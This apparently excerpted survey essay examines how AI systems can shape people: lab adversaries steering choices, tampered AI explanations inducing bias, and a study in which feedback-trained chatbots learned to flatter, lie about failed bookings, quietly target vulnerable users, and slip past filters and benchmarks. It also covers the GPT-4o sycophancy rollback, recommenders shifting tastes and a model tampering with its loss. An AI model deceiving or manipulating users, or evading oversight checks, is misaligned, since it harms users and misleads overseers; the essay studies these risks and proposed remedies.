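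The adversaries' tactics were specific to the learner they were trained on and lost most of their effect on the other. Q-learning chose the target option 73.4% of the time against a separate adversary trained on it, but only 55.2% of the time against the adversary trained on the human model. The human model chose the target option 58.1% of the time against the adversary trained on Q-learning.

#### What the steering cost people

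A simple hand-written rule did about as well as the trained adversary. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, rewarded the target in a regular pattern, at first on every second choice and later on every third, fourth or fifth. If a person tried the other square, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. The 262 participants chose the target 69.8% of the time.

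These people earned about 25 rewards each, no better than they could expect from tossing a coin. Those who split their choices most evenly earned 28 on average, while the rest earned 24.6, so being steered cost about three cents.

Measuring regret would not have revealed the steering. Each square had exactly 25 rewards, so always choosing the same square would have earned 25, about what people got. But they missed the extra rewards they would have found by moving between the squares.

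Accounts of the competition differ on what worked best. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that two versions of their rule, based on a psychological hunch that people like patterns, beat every other entry. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, compared quantitative models with psychological principles and concluded that the models were more successful. The two papers may be comparing different sets of entries, because the competition had one track for fixed reward schedules and another for rules that react to people's choices.

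### More mistakes from the same signals

In the response-inhibition task, people press the space bar when they see a common "go" signal and hold back when they see a rare "no-go" signal. The adversary could change only the order of the signals, and it received no information about how a particular person was responding.

The adversary spread the no-go signals across the session but put more of them late, when people in the original data had made more mistakes on them. Bunching them all at the end would probably have failed, because people would then have had to stay alert only briefly. With the adversary's placement, people made 2.2 more errors, an increase of 23%.

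Dezfouli and colleagues consider any significant change in such a bare task an achievement. However, they analysed only people who made fewer than 32 errors. They used the same cut-off in both conditions, but it could have removed some of the people the adversary affected most. The result is also weaker evidence of shaping than the result of the first task, because the extra errors may come from lapses of attention rather than from learning.

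### One method, two objectives

The trust game has an investor and a trustee. In each of 10 rounds, the investor receives 20 units and sends some of them, x, to the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee repays a share r of it. At the end of the round they have

investor: 20 − x + 3xr

trustee: 3x(1 − r)

The investor gains by investing only if the share the trustee repays is above one third. The adversary played the trustee and could repay 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so the person lost money by investing if it repaid 25% or less and gained if it repaid 50% or more.

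Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries on the same fitted network with the same algorithm. One received a reward each round equal to its own earnings. The other received nothing until the last round, when it lost a reward equal to the gap between the two players' total earnings. (The paper calls its baseline a "random investor", but the people in that condition were the investors, and the online demonstration listed in the supplement uses random repayments.)

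The adversary trained to maximize its own earnings began with high repayments, which encouraged people to invest more, and then cut repayments sharply. It repaid nothing in the last round, when no further investments could follow. If someone invested very little early on, it repaid up to 75% to encourage larger investments.

The adversary trained to equalize earnings also made large repayments on small early investments, and later repaid in proportion to what people sent. It repaid more overall, and people's investments rose over the rounds. When someone invested about 10 units, it repaid around 30%, which left each player with roughly 20.

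The adversary had to raise investments because small ones make equal payoffs impossible. If a person sends fewer than 5 units, they keep more than 15, while the trustee gets less than 15 even if it repays nothing. If the person sends x units, an equal split leaves each player with 10 + x, which is possible only when x is at least 5.

Equal earnings can still leave the person no better off, though. At x = 10, an equal split gives the investor 20, the same as investing nothing, and the trustee collects the whole gain from the tripling. At x = 20, each player gets 30. The second adversary was fairer than the first, but its objective scored these two outcomes equally and did not reward it for making people better off.

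Both adversaries built trust by being generous early on, so a person who saw only the first few rounds might have had trouble telling them apart. In later rounds, people had a better chance of noticing than in the two-square task because they saw every repayment, and they could stop investing. Dezfouli and colleagues call both programs adversaries but point out that the same framework can be used for cooperative goals.

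### Facing an extortionate program

People can resist in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, as they can in the trust game. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested whether people facing an extortion strategy give the best response, which is to cooperate every time. Sixty first-year biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four fixed programs, two extortionate and two generous. A generous program also makes cooperation the best response, but it is designed never to earn more than its partner. The researchers did not tell the students that their opponent was a computer.

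The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the theory predicts. The stronger one made €0.192 a round, while its partners made about €0.13, based on their average total earnings minus the €10 show-up fee. But the generous programs earned even more, about €0.24 a round, because people cooperated with them 67.7% of the time and with the extortionate ones only 34.2% of the time.

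People lost money by resisting extortion. Cooperating 10% less with the stronger extortioner cost a person €0.011 a round and the program €0.029. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing a generous program.

In the paper, cooperation with extortioners was low from the start, at 30.3% in the first ten rounds, and rose slightly to 39.7% in the last ten, a change too small to be statistically significant. These results don't support the claim in the Max Planck Society's press release, *Extortioners are only temporarily successful*, that most people sooner or later notice the bad faith and stop cooperating.

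It is also unclear to what extent people were deliberately punishing the program. More than half said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions, which suggests that some were. But people cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time otherwise. Someone who simply copies their opponent's moves will cooperate less with an extortioner, because it defects often, even if they never notice that it is taking an unfair share.

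#### When people give in

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a variation on this design with 256 students. The researchers told some students that their opponent was a computer, and they let some play 500 rounds. The opponents were the stronger extortionate program and the stronger generous program from the earlier study.

Extortion scored higher than generosity only when people both knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that in this condition the extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. Each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. People cooperated with the extortioner in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. The payoff relations that the two programs enforce imply that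 people averaged about 1.65 points a round against the extortioner and about 2.75 against the generous program.

Telling people that they faced a machine did not protect them. It may have removed their main defence, since people seem less inclined to demand fairness from a program than from another person. With more rounds to learn, they moved closer to the best response, which an extortion strategy relies on. Refusing to cooperate could not have changed the programs' strategies, which were fixed.

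People who try extortion on one another have mixed success. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion worked only where it was part of a Nash equilibrium, and otherwise made cooperation break down. Power helps the extortioner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the more powerful players averaged 27.1 cents if they extorted and 22.1 cents if they did not, while partners of extortioners got 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. Extortioners in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* earned more than generous players only because of a €10 bonus for being competitive.

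### Altered explanations

The trained adversaries influenced people through real rewards and repayments. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (NeurIPS 2024), Li and Yin instead changed what people were told about an AI system's reasons. Participants made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. For each judgement, they saw an AI recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each feature of the case had contributed to the recommendation.

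As in the adversary experiments, the researchers first fitted a model to people's behaviour, using 42 to 80 participants for each of four tasks. The model predicted a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation with 65% to 79% accuracy. The researchers then gradually adjusted the scores in the explanation until the model predicted the decision they wanted. They did not change the recommendation, and the altered scores still had to support it when added together.

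In the harmful version, the target was a biased decision, such as judging that men had high incomes and women had low ones. Compared with explanations from two standard methods, altered explanations made people's errors significantly more uneven between groups on at least one of two measures in three of the four tasks. In the fourth task, judging whether a text was toxic, the result was only marginally significant. In the benign version, the target was the decision most likely to be correct, and people's accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

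People who received altered explanations rated them about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as other people rated the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude from this that people generally failed to detect anything abnormal. Each participant saw only one kind, so nobody could compare a genuine explanation with a false one. The ratings show that the alterations aroused no general distrust, but someone told to look for tampering might have found it.

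Even the benign explanations were false, because they were computed without access to the AI system whose reasoning they supposedly described. The two-square adversary, by contrast, always delivered the rewards it had assigned and misled people only by controlling which rewards they saw. The explanation study also involves no shaping of learning, since its model treats each judgement separately and the explanations did not adapt to a person's earlier behaviour.

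### How far the laboratory results reach

None of the experiments described here is presented as opponent shaping, although the adversary in the two-square task fits the definition. The closest 2025 work uses either a hand-written rule, as Shani-Narkiss and colleagues did, or a machine that adapts while it plays. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025), people recruited online played a repeated game with a learning machine. Each person tried to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible, and its size showed their current cost.

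The display in that experiment comes from *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023), which compared people's play with several theoretical predictions, including the Nash equilibrium, a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the human and a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium led by the machine. In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower's action, much as a tit-for-tat player does, rather than to a single action.

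Work on persuasion has moved faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems shifted people's policy views more than elite debaters did. They measured persuasion within a conversation, not the shaping of how people learn.

The stakes in the adversary experiments were tiny. Participants received 40 cents, and some tasks added a cent for each smiley face or unit earned, so few participants had much reason to look for a hidden pattern. A session lasted 100 choices, 350 signals or 10 rounds, depending on the task, and the experiments did not test whether any effect continued afterward. The adversary also had far more control than it would have outside a laboratory, since it set every reward the person could get in the two-square task.

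An adversary might also be able to exceed 70%. Each one worked under a constraint meant to make its job difficult, and it learned from a few hundred people doing a task not designed to reveal their weaknesses. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that a fitted model may predict people badly once an adversary pushes them into situations that the original data did not cover. They propose collecting new data from people facing the adversary, refitting the model and training the adversary again. They did not try this, but a chatbot trained on its users' feedback can go through a similar cycle in ordinary use.

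## Chatbots and recommenders trained on people's reactions

The laboratory adversaries steered people using a network fitted to how people learn. A chatbot trained on its users' ratings has no such network. Its training makes highly rated replies more likely and treats the users as fixed. That makes it a naive learner, but it can still learn to manipulate people, because a manipulative reply sometimes gets a better rating than an honest one.

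### A chatbot rewarded for approval

Companies can collect user ratings for free, and the ratings track customer satisfaction, which companies care about. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how training on such ratings can affect a language model. Other language models, rather than real people, played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.

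The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, labelled the best-rated sixteenth thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down, and updated the chatbot with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples. The updated chatbot then produced the conversations for the next round. It could discover new behaviour only through random variation in its replies.

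Nothing in this procedure predicts how users will change. The simulated users also didn't learn between rounds, because the models that played them received no training. The chatbot therefore did not learn its behavior by shaping another learner.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to keep up a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
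| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | The user's question gives away their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

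Williams and colleagues decided what their users would reward, so it is not very surprising that training eventually produced harmful behaviour. The speed is more worrying, because the behaviour appeared within a few rounds even though it went directly against the model's safety training and the method explores very little. The same thing happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and with a simpler training method that copies only the best conversations.

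In the advice setting, training rewarded the chatbot, a naive learner, for changing the user's decision. The conversation continued after the user had decided, and in the simulation the harmful choice turned out well, which raised the later ratings. A naive player in the prisoner's dilemma likewise takes account of how tit-for-tat will react later in the same episode.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their setup are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that keeps failing and harmful choices that are rewarded. They set out to show that the behaviour can emerge, and did not estimate how often it does. They also point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real people about whether an answer was correct, though the stakes were lower.

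### Two users in a hundred

Most people in a therapy-like conversation would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, so the researchers split the simulated users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to replies that validated their harmful wishes, and the others gave good ratings to sound advice. The chatbot received background information about each gameable user, with hints that the person was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot.

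When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and kept giving the others appropriate advice.

A chatbot can earn higher ratings by targeting even a small group of gameable users, as an example with invented ratings illustrates. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate them 2 and 8. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone sound advice earns an average rating of 7.92, encouraging everyone earns 2.14, and encouraging only the gameable users earns 8.02. Targeting raises the average by only 0.1 over giving everyone sound advice, so a developer watching the average would see little change. But it raises the rating of each conversation with a gameable user by 5 points, and if the chatbot can tell the groups apart, other users' ratings don't fall.

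If the chatbot can't tell gameable users from others, the same ratings give encouragement a higher expected rating only when the chance that a user is gameable exceeds about 55%. In one version of the experiment, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, in equal numbers, so the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which kind it had. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others.

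The cue can be unrelated to vulnerability. In another version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to treat people who liked red as gameable. It learned this faster than it had learned from hints about gullibility. Williams and colleagues suspect that telling a safety-trained model that someone is gullible makes it more careful at first.

A targeted user will have trouble noticing that they are being treated differently. Someone whose flight doesn't exist will eventually find out, but someone who receives encouragement sees only their own conversation and can't tell that other people get better advice.

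Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. The researchers ran their trained models on published benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, and the scores often didn't change. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently than it had before training. A benchmark will miss behaviour that depends on a cue if its questions don't contain the cue.

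The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified its harmful replies as being for the user's own good, sometimes while planning what to leave out. A language model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this apparent evidence of intent.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

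The researchers mixed standard safety data into every round of training, up to 75% of the total, but harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell. The models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks did improve, so a developer relying on those scores would have been falsely reassured.

They also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably.

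The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and politics settings, it caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. For example, the chatbot told someone who wanted film festival tickets that subtitles can be tiring. The user never finds out that the tool failed, so this may be harder to catch than the lie.

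Carroll (2024) compared this to whack-a-mole in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiments. Hiding the failure still earns better ratings, so when a filter blocks one way of hiding it, the chatbot learns another. It is unclear whether repeated filtering and training would produce an honest chatbot or one whose manipulation no detector picks up.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

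A milder case involved real users, after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

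The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user can sometimes make sycophancy worse. This explanation is the company's own, and because several changes were made at once, the contribution of the thumbs signal can't be determined from this episode.

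OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good, but the tests a model had to pass did not include one for sycophancy. Although some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly" off, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so it was unlikely to reveal a problem with those ratings.

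VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the withdrawal followed widespread complaints from users that the model was excessively flattering and even supported delusions. People could evidently like single replies enough to approve of them and still object to the overall pattern. They could also compare their experiences, because the flattery was so widespread. If the model had flattered only 2% of them, there would probably have been far fewer complaints.

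OpenAI gave no figure for how much more sycophantic the update was, so it is hard to compare with other models. The simulated experiments used models far smaller and older than the chatbots people use in 2026, so they show what this kind of training can do but provide little evidence of how common the problem is in current products.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This change might well reduce flattery that people soon tire of, but it could also reward the system for changing what satisfies them.

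### What people click now and what they want later

In the therapy setting, the conversation ends after a single reply, so the chatbot's reward depends on how the user reacts to that reply, not on what the user wants or believes a week later. If the encouragement deepens a gambling habit, the training update does not reward the chatbot for that effect.

Williams and colleagues call the behavior they found "feedback gaming" because the chatbot exploits weaknesses in how users already give ratings. They would reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's values.

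Gaming could still lead to lasting changes in people's tastes outside a simulation. People who have grown used to flattery would also rate the next version of the chatbot, and its training would take their new tastes as given, just as the retraining forecaster takes last week's results as given. Tastes could then drift for years even if no single update was optimized to change them.

Recommender systems, which choose what people see in a feed, make it easier to separate the two kinds of influence. Suppose uₜ stands for what a user likes at step t, and the user's engagement depends on uₜ and on the items shown. A recommender can then pursue either of two objectives:

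next click: at each step, maximize engagementₜ with uₜ as given

long run: maximize engagement₁ + engagement₂ + …, where each uₜ depends on what the recommender showed earlier

A recommender trained for long-run reward earns more if it moves people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Training for the next click doesn't reward changing tomorrow's tastes, although what the recommender shows today may change them anyway.

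Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender and its users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130°. Users whose tastes were near 80° or 270° chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also gradually came to prefer the kind of content they expected to see.

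The long-run recommender drove users strongly into one region of the circle. The next-click recommender pushed them the same way, but much less. The researchers valued the items that users chose under three sets of tastes: the users' current ones, their initial ones, and the ones they would have developed if a recommender had shown them random items. They call the last set "natural".

| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
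|---|---|---|---|
| Next click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next click, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, with items that users would have found worthless at the start.

The last two rows show the proposed remedy, which rewards the recommender equally for three things: engagement, how much the same items would be worth under users' initial tastes, and how much they would be worth under users' natural tastes. With this change, the long-run recommender left people much closer to where they would otherwise have been. The scores under those tastes also rose, but this is weak evidence that users were better off, since training rewarded those scores directly. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies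 would accept it willingly.

A company couldn't observe people's tastes directly, so the researchers also fitted a neural network to records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, and used it to predict how their tastes would change. Long-run recommenders trained on these predictions behaved much like those trained on the simulated users themselves. The network correctly ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, but its largest error was for the unpenalized one, which most needed flagging. It gave that recommender a total score of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36.

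Whether a system models how people learn is a poor guide to whether it will influence them. The ordinary next-click recommender changes people's tastes without modeling how they change, while the penalized recommender needs such a model to avoid changing them.

These results come from a simulation that the researchers designed so that manipulation would benefit a long-run recommender, and they say that not every real setting will be like that. Their baseline is also debatable, because a feed of random items only roughly approximates having no recommender, and the penalty applies to every departure from that baseline, including a new interest that the user is glad to have found.

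### Which preferences should count

That last problem also arises with AI assistants. Suppose Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask whether the assistant should serve her earlier or later preferences. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health until she enjoys fast food without guilt. She ends up satisfied, though the idea would have horrified her at the start.

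The paper extends the usual mathematical model of a decision problem by letting the person's reward function change. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value a person in state of mind θ places on an action a that leads from situation s to s′. The action can also change θ. Because the same action can have different values under different θ, the designer has to choose which θ to use to evaluate it.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, which turns him into a believer. Bob initially values this at −100, but once he is a believer, he values seeing more of the same at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 and each step counts according to how Bob feels at the time, showing him conspiracy theories is worth a total of 0 over two steps, 100 over three, and 800 over ten.

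So a short horizon would protect Bob, but it wouldn't protect everyone. Clickbait gets a click now but loses trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will use it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Shortening the horizon removes some incentives to influence people, but it also stops the system from accounting for the long-term damage done by other kinds of influence.

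A system that goes by a person's original preferences gains nothing by changing what counts as success, but it can still have reason to influence the person. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will work to keep him that way, even if he later has doubts. It may also change people as a side effect. Derek, another of the paper's characters, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he values every step at −10. In Demski's terms, the system has a stop-gradient on Derek's preferences, but it still changes them.

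Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of who should judge, and find fault with all of them.

| Who judges the system's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Over a long horizon, it can pay to change them |
| The person at the end | It can pay to change them even in one step |
| The person at the start | Locks in their early views, and may still change them |
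| The person they would have become without the system | Rules out help to develop in better ways, and may still change them |
| The person at each moment, with any influence on their preferences forbidden | May leave the system with little it can do |
| The person at each moment, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One version of the person, picked as the right one | Someone has to pick it |
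| Every version the person could become, each at least as well off as without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The payoffs don't determine whether influencing Bob is right, so more data about him wouldn't settle the question. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, and every payoff stayed the same, many people would then want the influence.

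Watching what people do afterwards may not help either. Ward (2022) proves in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* that if a manipulator can make anyone behave in any way, and doesn't tailor that behaviour to the person, then nobody can infer from the behaviour what the person wants. Real systems have far less power than that, but an observer who can't tell whether someone has been manipulated still can't tell how far to trust their ratings.

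Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. The last row of their table gives the most cautious standard, which the update to GPT-4o would presumably have failed. A plan to weight long-term satisfaction is less demanding. It would catch flattery that people come to resent, but it would count Alice as a success because she is happy eating fast food.

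## Whether a learner that holds others fixed stays that way

Training a recommender only on the next click gives its users' tastes some protection, but only while that restriction lasts. Demski's *Partial Agency* argues that selection processes favour partial agents by default, meaning agents that ignore some useful channels of influence. Demski says he used to expect attempts to engineer such agents to fail, because he assumed something like the view that further training, or a competitor, would produce a version that collects the reward they miss.

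### Free riders

Suppose a neural network answers a series of questions and gets a correction after each one. Suppose also that a slightly wrong answer to question 1 would make question 2 easier, adding 0.1 to the loss on question 1 and taking 1 off the loss on question 2. The wrong answer would lower the total loss by 0.9, but gradient descent handles the questions one at a time. On question 1, it weakens whatever produced the wrong answer. On question 2, it strengthens whatever produced the right answer, but it takes the question as given, so the parts of the network that made the question easier get no extra credit.

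Demski compares the parts that benefit without contributing to parasites. They get the same reward on question 2 and lose nothing on question 1, so over time they displace the parts that manipulate. Manipulation could survive if the parts that produce it also exploit the easier question, but Demski considers this fragile because any other part that can answer the easier question gets a share of the reward. Reinforcement learning over many steps is different because it credits earlier actions with later rewards.

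A commenter traced all this to the assumption that data points are independent, which prevents a learner from modelling how one answer affects the next question. Demski at first agreed, then decided that the independence assumption wasn't the cause. His counterexample is Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that averages over every computable hypothesis and doesn't assume independence. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation.

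Suppose one hypothesis, the manipulator, holds 99% of the weight and makes odd forecasts every other day that make the next day easy to predict. It gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.4 on the first day of each pair and 0.9 on the second. A rival hypothesis with the other 1% gives 0.5 and 0.9. The ratio of the manipulator's weight to its rival's falls by a fifth on the first day and stays the same on the second, when both weights are multiplied by 0.9. After 21 pairs of days, the rival has more weight. By then the manipulator no longer controls the published forecast, and the manipulation fades.

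This works because the predictor does not track which hypothesis was in control when the days became easy to predict. It also works only if another hypothesis can predict the easy days without taking the losses needed to make them easy.

A partial agent can still be harmful. Demski's other example is natural selection, which favors genes that reproduce more than their competitors. A gene can therefore spread by reducing the fertility of organisms that don't carry it, even if this shrinks the population.

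### Objections from the discussion

Wei Dai, replying to the post, pointed out that the argument covers only influence on later questions. A capable enough model could also tamper with the current question. If it had acquired a goal about the loss value stored in memory, it might output a string that exploits a software flaw to overwrite that value. Another commenter thought this unlikely, because such a goal requires a complicated model of the computer and training should find simpler goals first. Dai answered that the simpler goals would score slightly worse on varied data, so enough training might replace them. Demski agreed with Dai that myopia, caring only about the present step, is a weaker condition than optimizing in one direction only. *IID vs Myopia* defines myopia by how much each decision should count each reward, and this definition doesn't seem to cover stop-gradients either.

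Another objection is that training evaluates only behaviour. A system with wider goals may behave myopically because it discounts the future or because it is being deceptive. Demski's post allows for part of this. Training can produce what he calls an inner optimizer, a model that searches for ways to reach some goal. Such a model could answer myopically in training while valuing something longer-term. It would also weaken the free-rider argument, because all the credit would go to one coherent structure that few other parts could exploit.

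The same commenter suggested that fuller agency may be simpler to represent, since ignoring a channel that affects the result is mathematically odd and a learning process that prefers simple models might penalize it. Demski accepted the point about simplicity but replied that if training disincentivizes manipulation, manipulators lose in the limit, however common they were at the start. Actual training has to stop at some point, and Demski conceded that manipulators might still turn up in practice.

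Another commenter doubted that any restriction would survive in a system that can reason. The commenter argued that if the system is really trying to maximize some simple function of the world's history, it can work out that the restriction makes it do worse, and drop it. Demski answered that he was claiming only that "if the rules of the game remain intact we can incentivise partial agency". He noted that humans are intelligent enough to change the rules that evolution set. The commenter accepted the narrower claim but still expected such restrictions to handicap powerful systems too much, or not to work on them at all.

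The narrower claim is plausible, but it assumes the rules stay intact. This leaves out the systems people worry about most, since a system that could interfere with its own training would not leave them intact. For weaker systems, the more practical problem is that the people training them can change the rules without noticing.

### An outer loop that counts what the inner rule ignores

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with two very small environments they call unit tests. In each, a learner can improve its results by doing its task better or by changing the data it will face next. An incentive is "hidden" if it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't. A learner fails the test if it pursues an incentive that was supposed to stay hidden.

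The first test is a prediction problem with two random targets, both averaging zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one target makes the other constant at the next step. If both targets have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives a total expected squared error of 2. Keeping one prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the error on that target but removes the error of 1 on the other, which lowers the total to 1.25. The gradient on the current step reflects only the 0.25 increase, so ordinary training moves the prediction back to 0.

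In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to count only its current reward, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

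They then added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. It runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth, then varies the settings at random. Each learner's update rule and the tests' scoring stayed the same, but learners in large populations now often failed in both tests.

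The table shows how this can happen. Each learner has its own copy of the environment, so one that happens to cooperate often usually plays against a cooperative past self. It scores about 0, while a habitual defector scores about −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. The cooperator's own updates keep pushing it towards defection, but copying can spread cooperation faster than those updates reduce it. Failure was more likely with larger populations, because they contain more extreme learners, and with shorter intervals, because they allow more rounds of copying.

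A commenter on Demski's post had suggested that evolutionary algorithms would tend to produce non-myopic models, but marked the argument as apparently incorrect after an exchange with Demski. The experiments used population-based training, which combines evolution with gradient learning, so they don't confirm the original claim about the long run. They do show that selecting among whole learners can reward behavior that gradient updates within each learner don't reward.

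#### No outer loop needed

Some learners failed even when the outer loop acted after every step, so a longer time horizon can't fully explain the failures. Krueger and colleagues suspected that the outer loop was also picking up a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too. They tested the two explanations separately. An outer loop that used an ordinary reinforcement-learning rule to maximize reward over several steps produced cooperation only when the interval between its actions was longer than one step.

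To test the correlation alone, they used Q-learning without an outer loop. The agent ignored all future reward and kept a running estimate of what each move earns. If its previous move were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would appear to earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that usually repeats its previous move mostly gets the rewards for matching moves, which are −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. In three of the five runs shown in the paper, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

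So a developer who sets the weight on future rewards to zero may still get a learner that acts as if the weight were positive. The forecaster that learned to publish 0 by averaging its past scores had the same fault.

#### Swapping environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through the copies of the environment. The benefit of one learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next, which restores the free riding Demski described. Context swapping cut failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, except in small populations with very short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

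The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender. In the simulation, users become more interested in the topics they are shown, and those who like what they see visit more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, it changed interests more than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If so, a weak prototype passing such a test is little evidence that its successor would pass.

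### Leaving out a path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, build the restriction into the objective itself. They call part of an agent's environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might qualify. Write Z(a) for what happens to the delicate part if the agent takes action a, and U for the agent's total reward. In simplified notation, the choice is between

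standard objective: maximize U(a, Z(a)) over a

path-specific objective: maximize U(a, Z(ā)) over a

where ā is a default action that the designer picks in advance. The agent then gets credit for everything its action achieves except what it achieves by changing Z. These are the forms that separated the Stackelberg leader from the Nash player, with a default in place of the equilibrium strategy.

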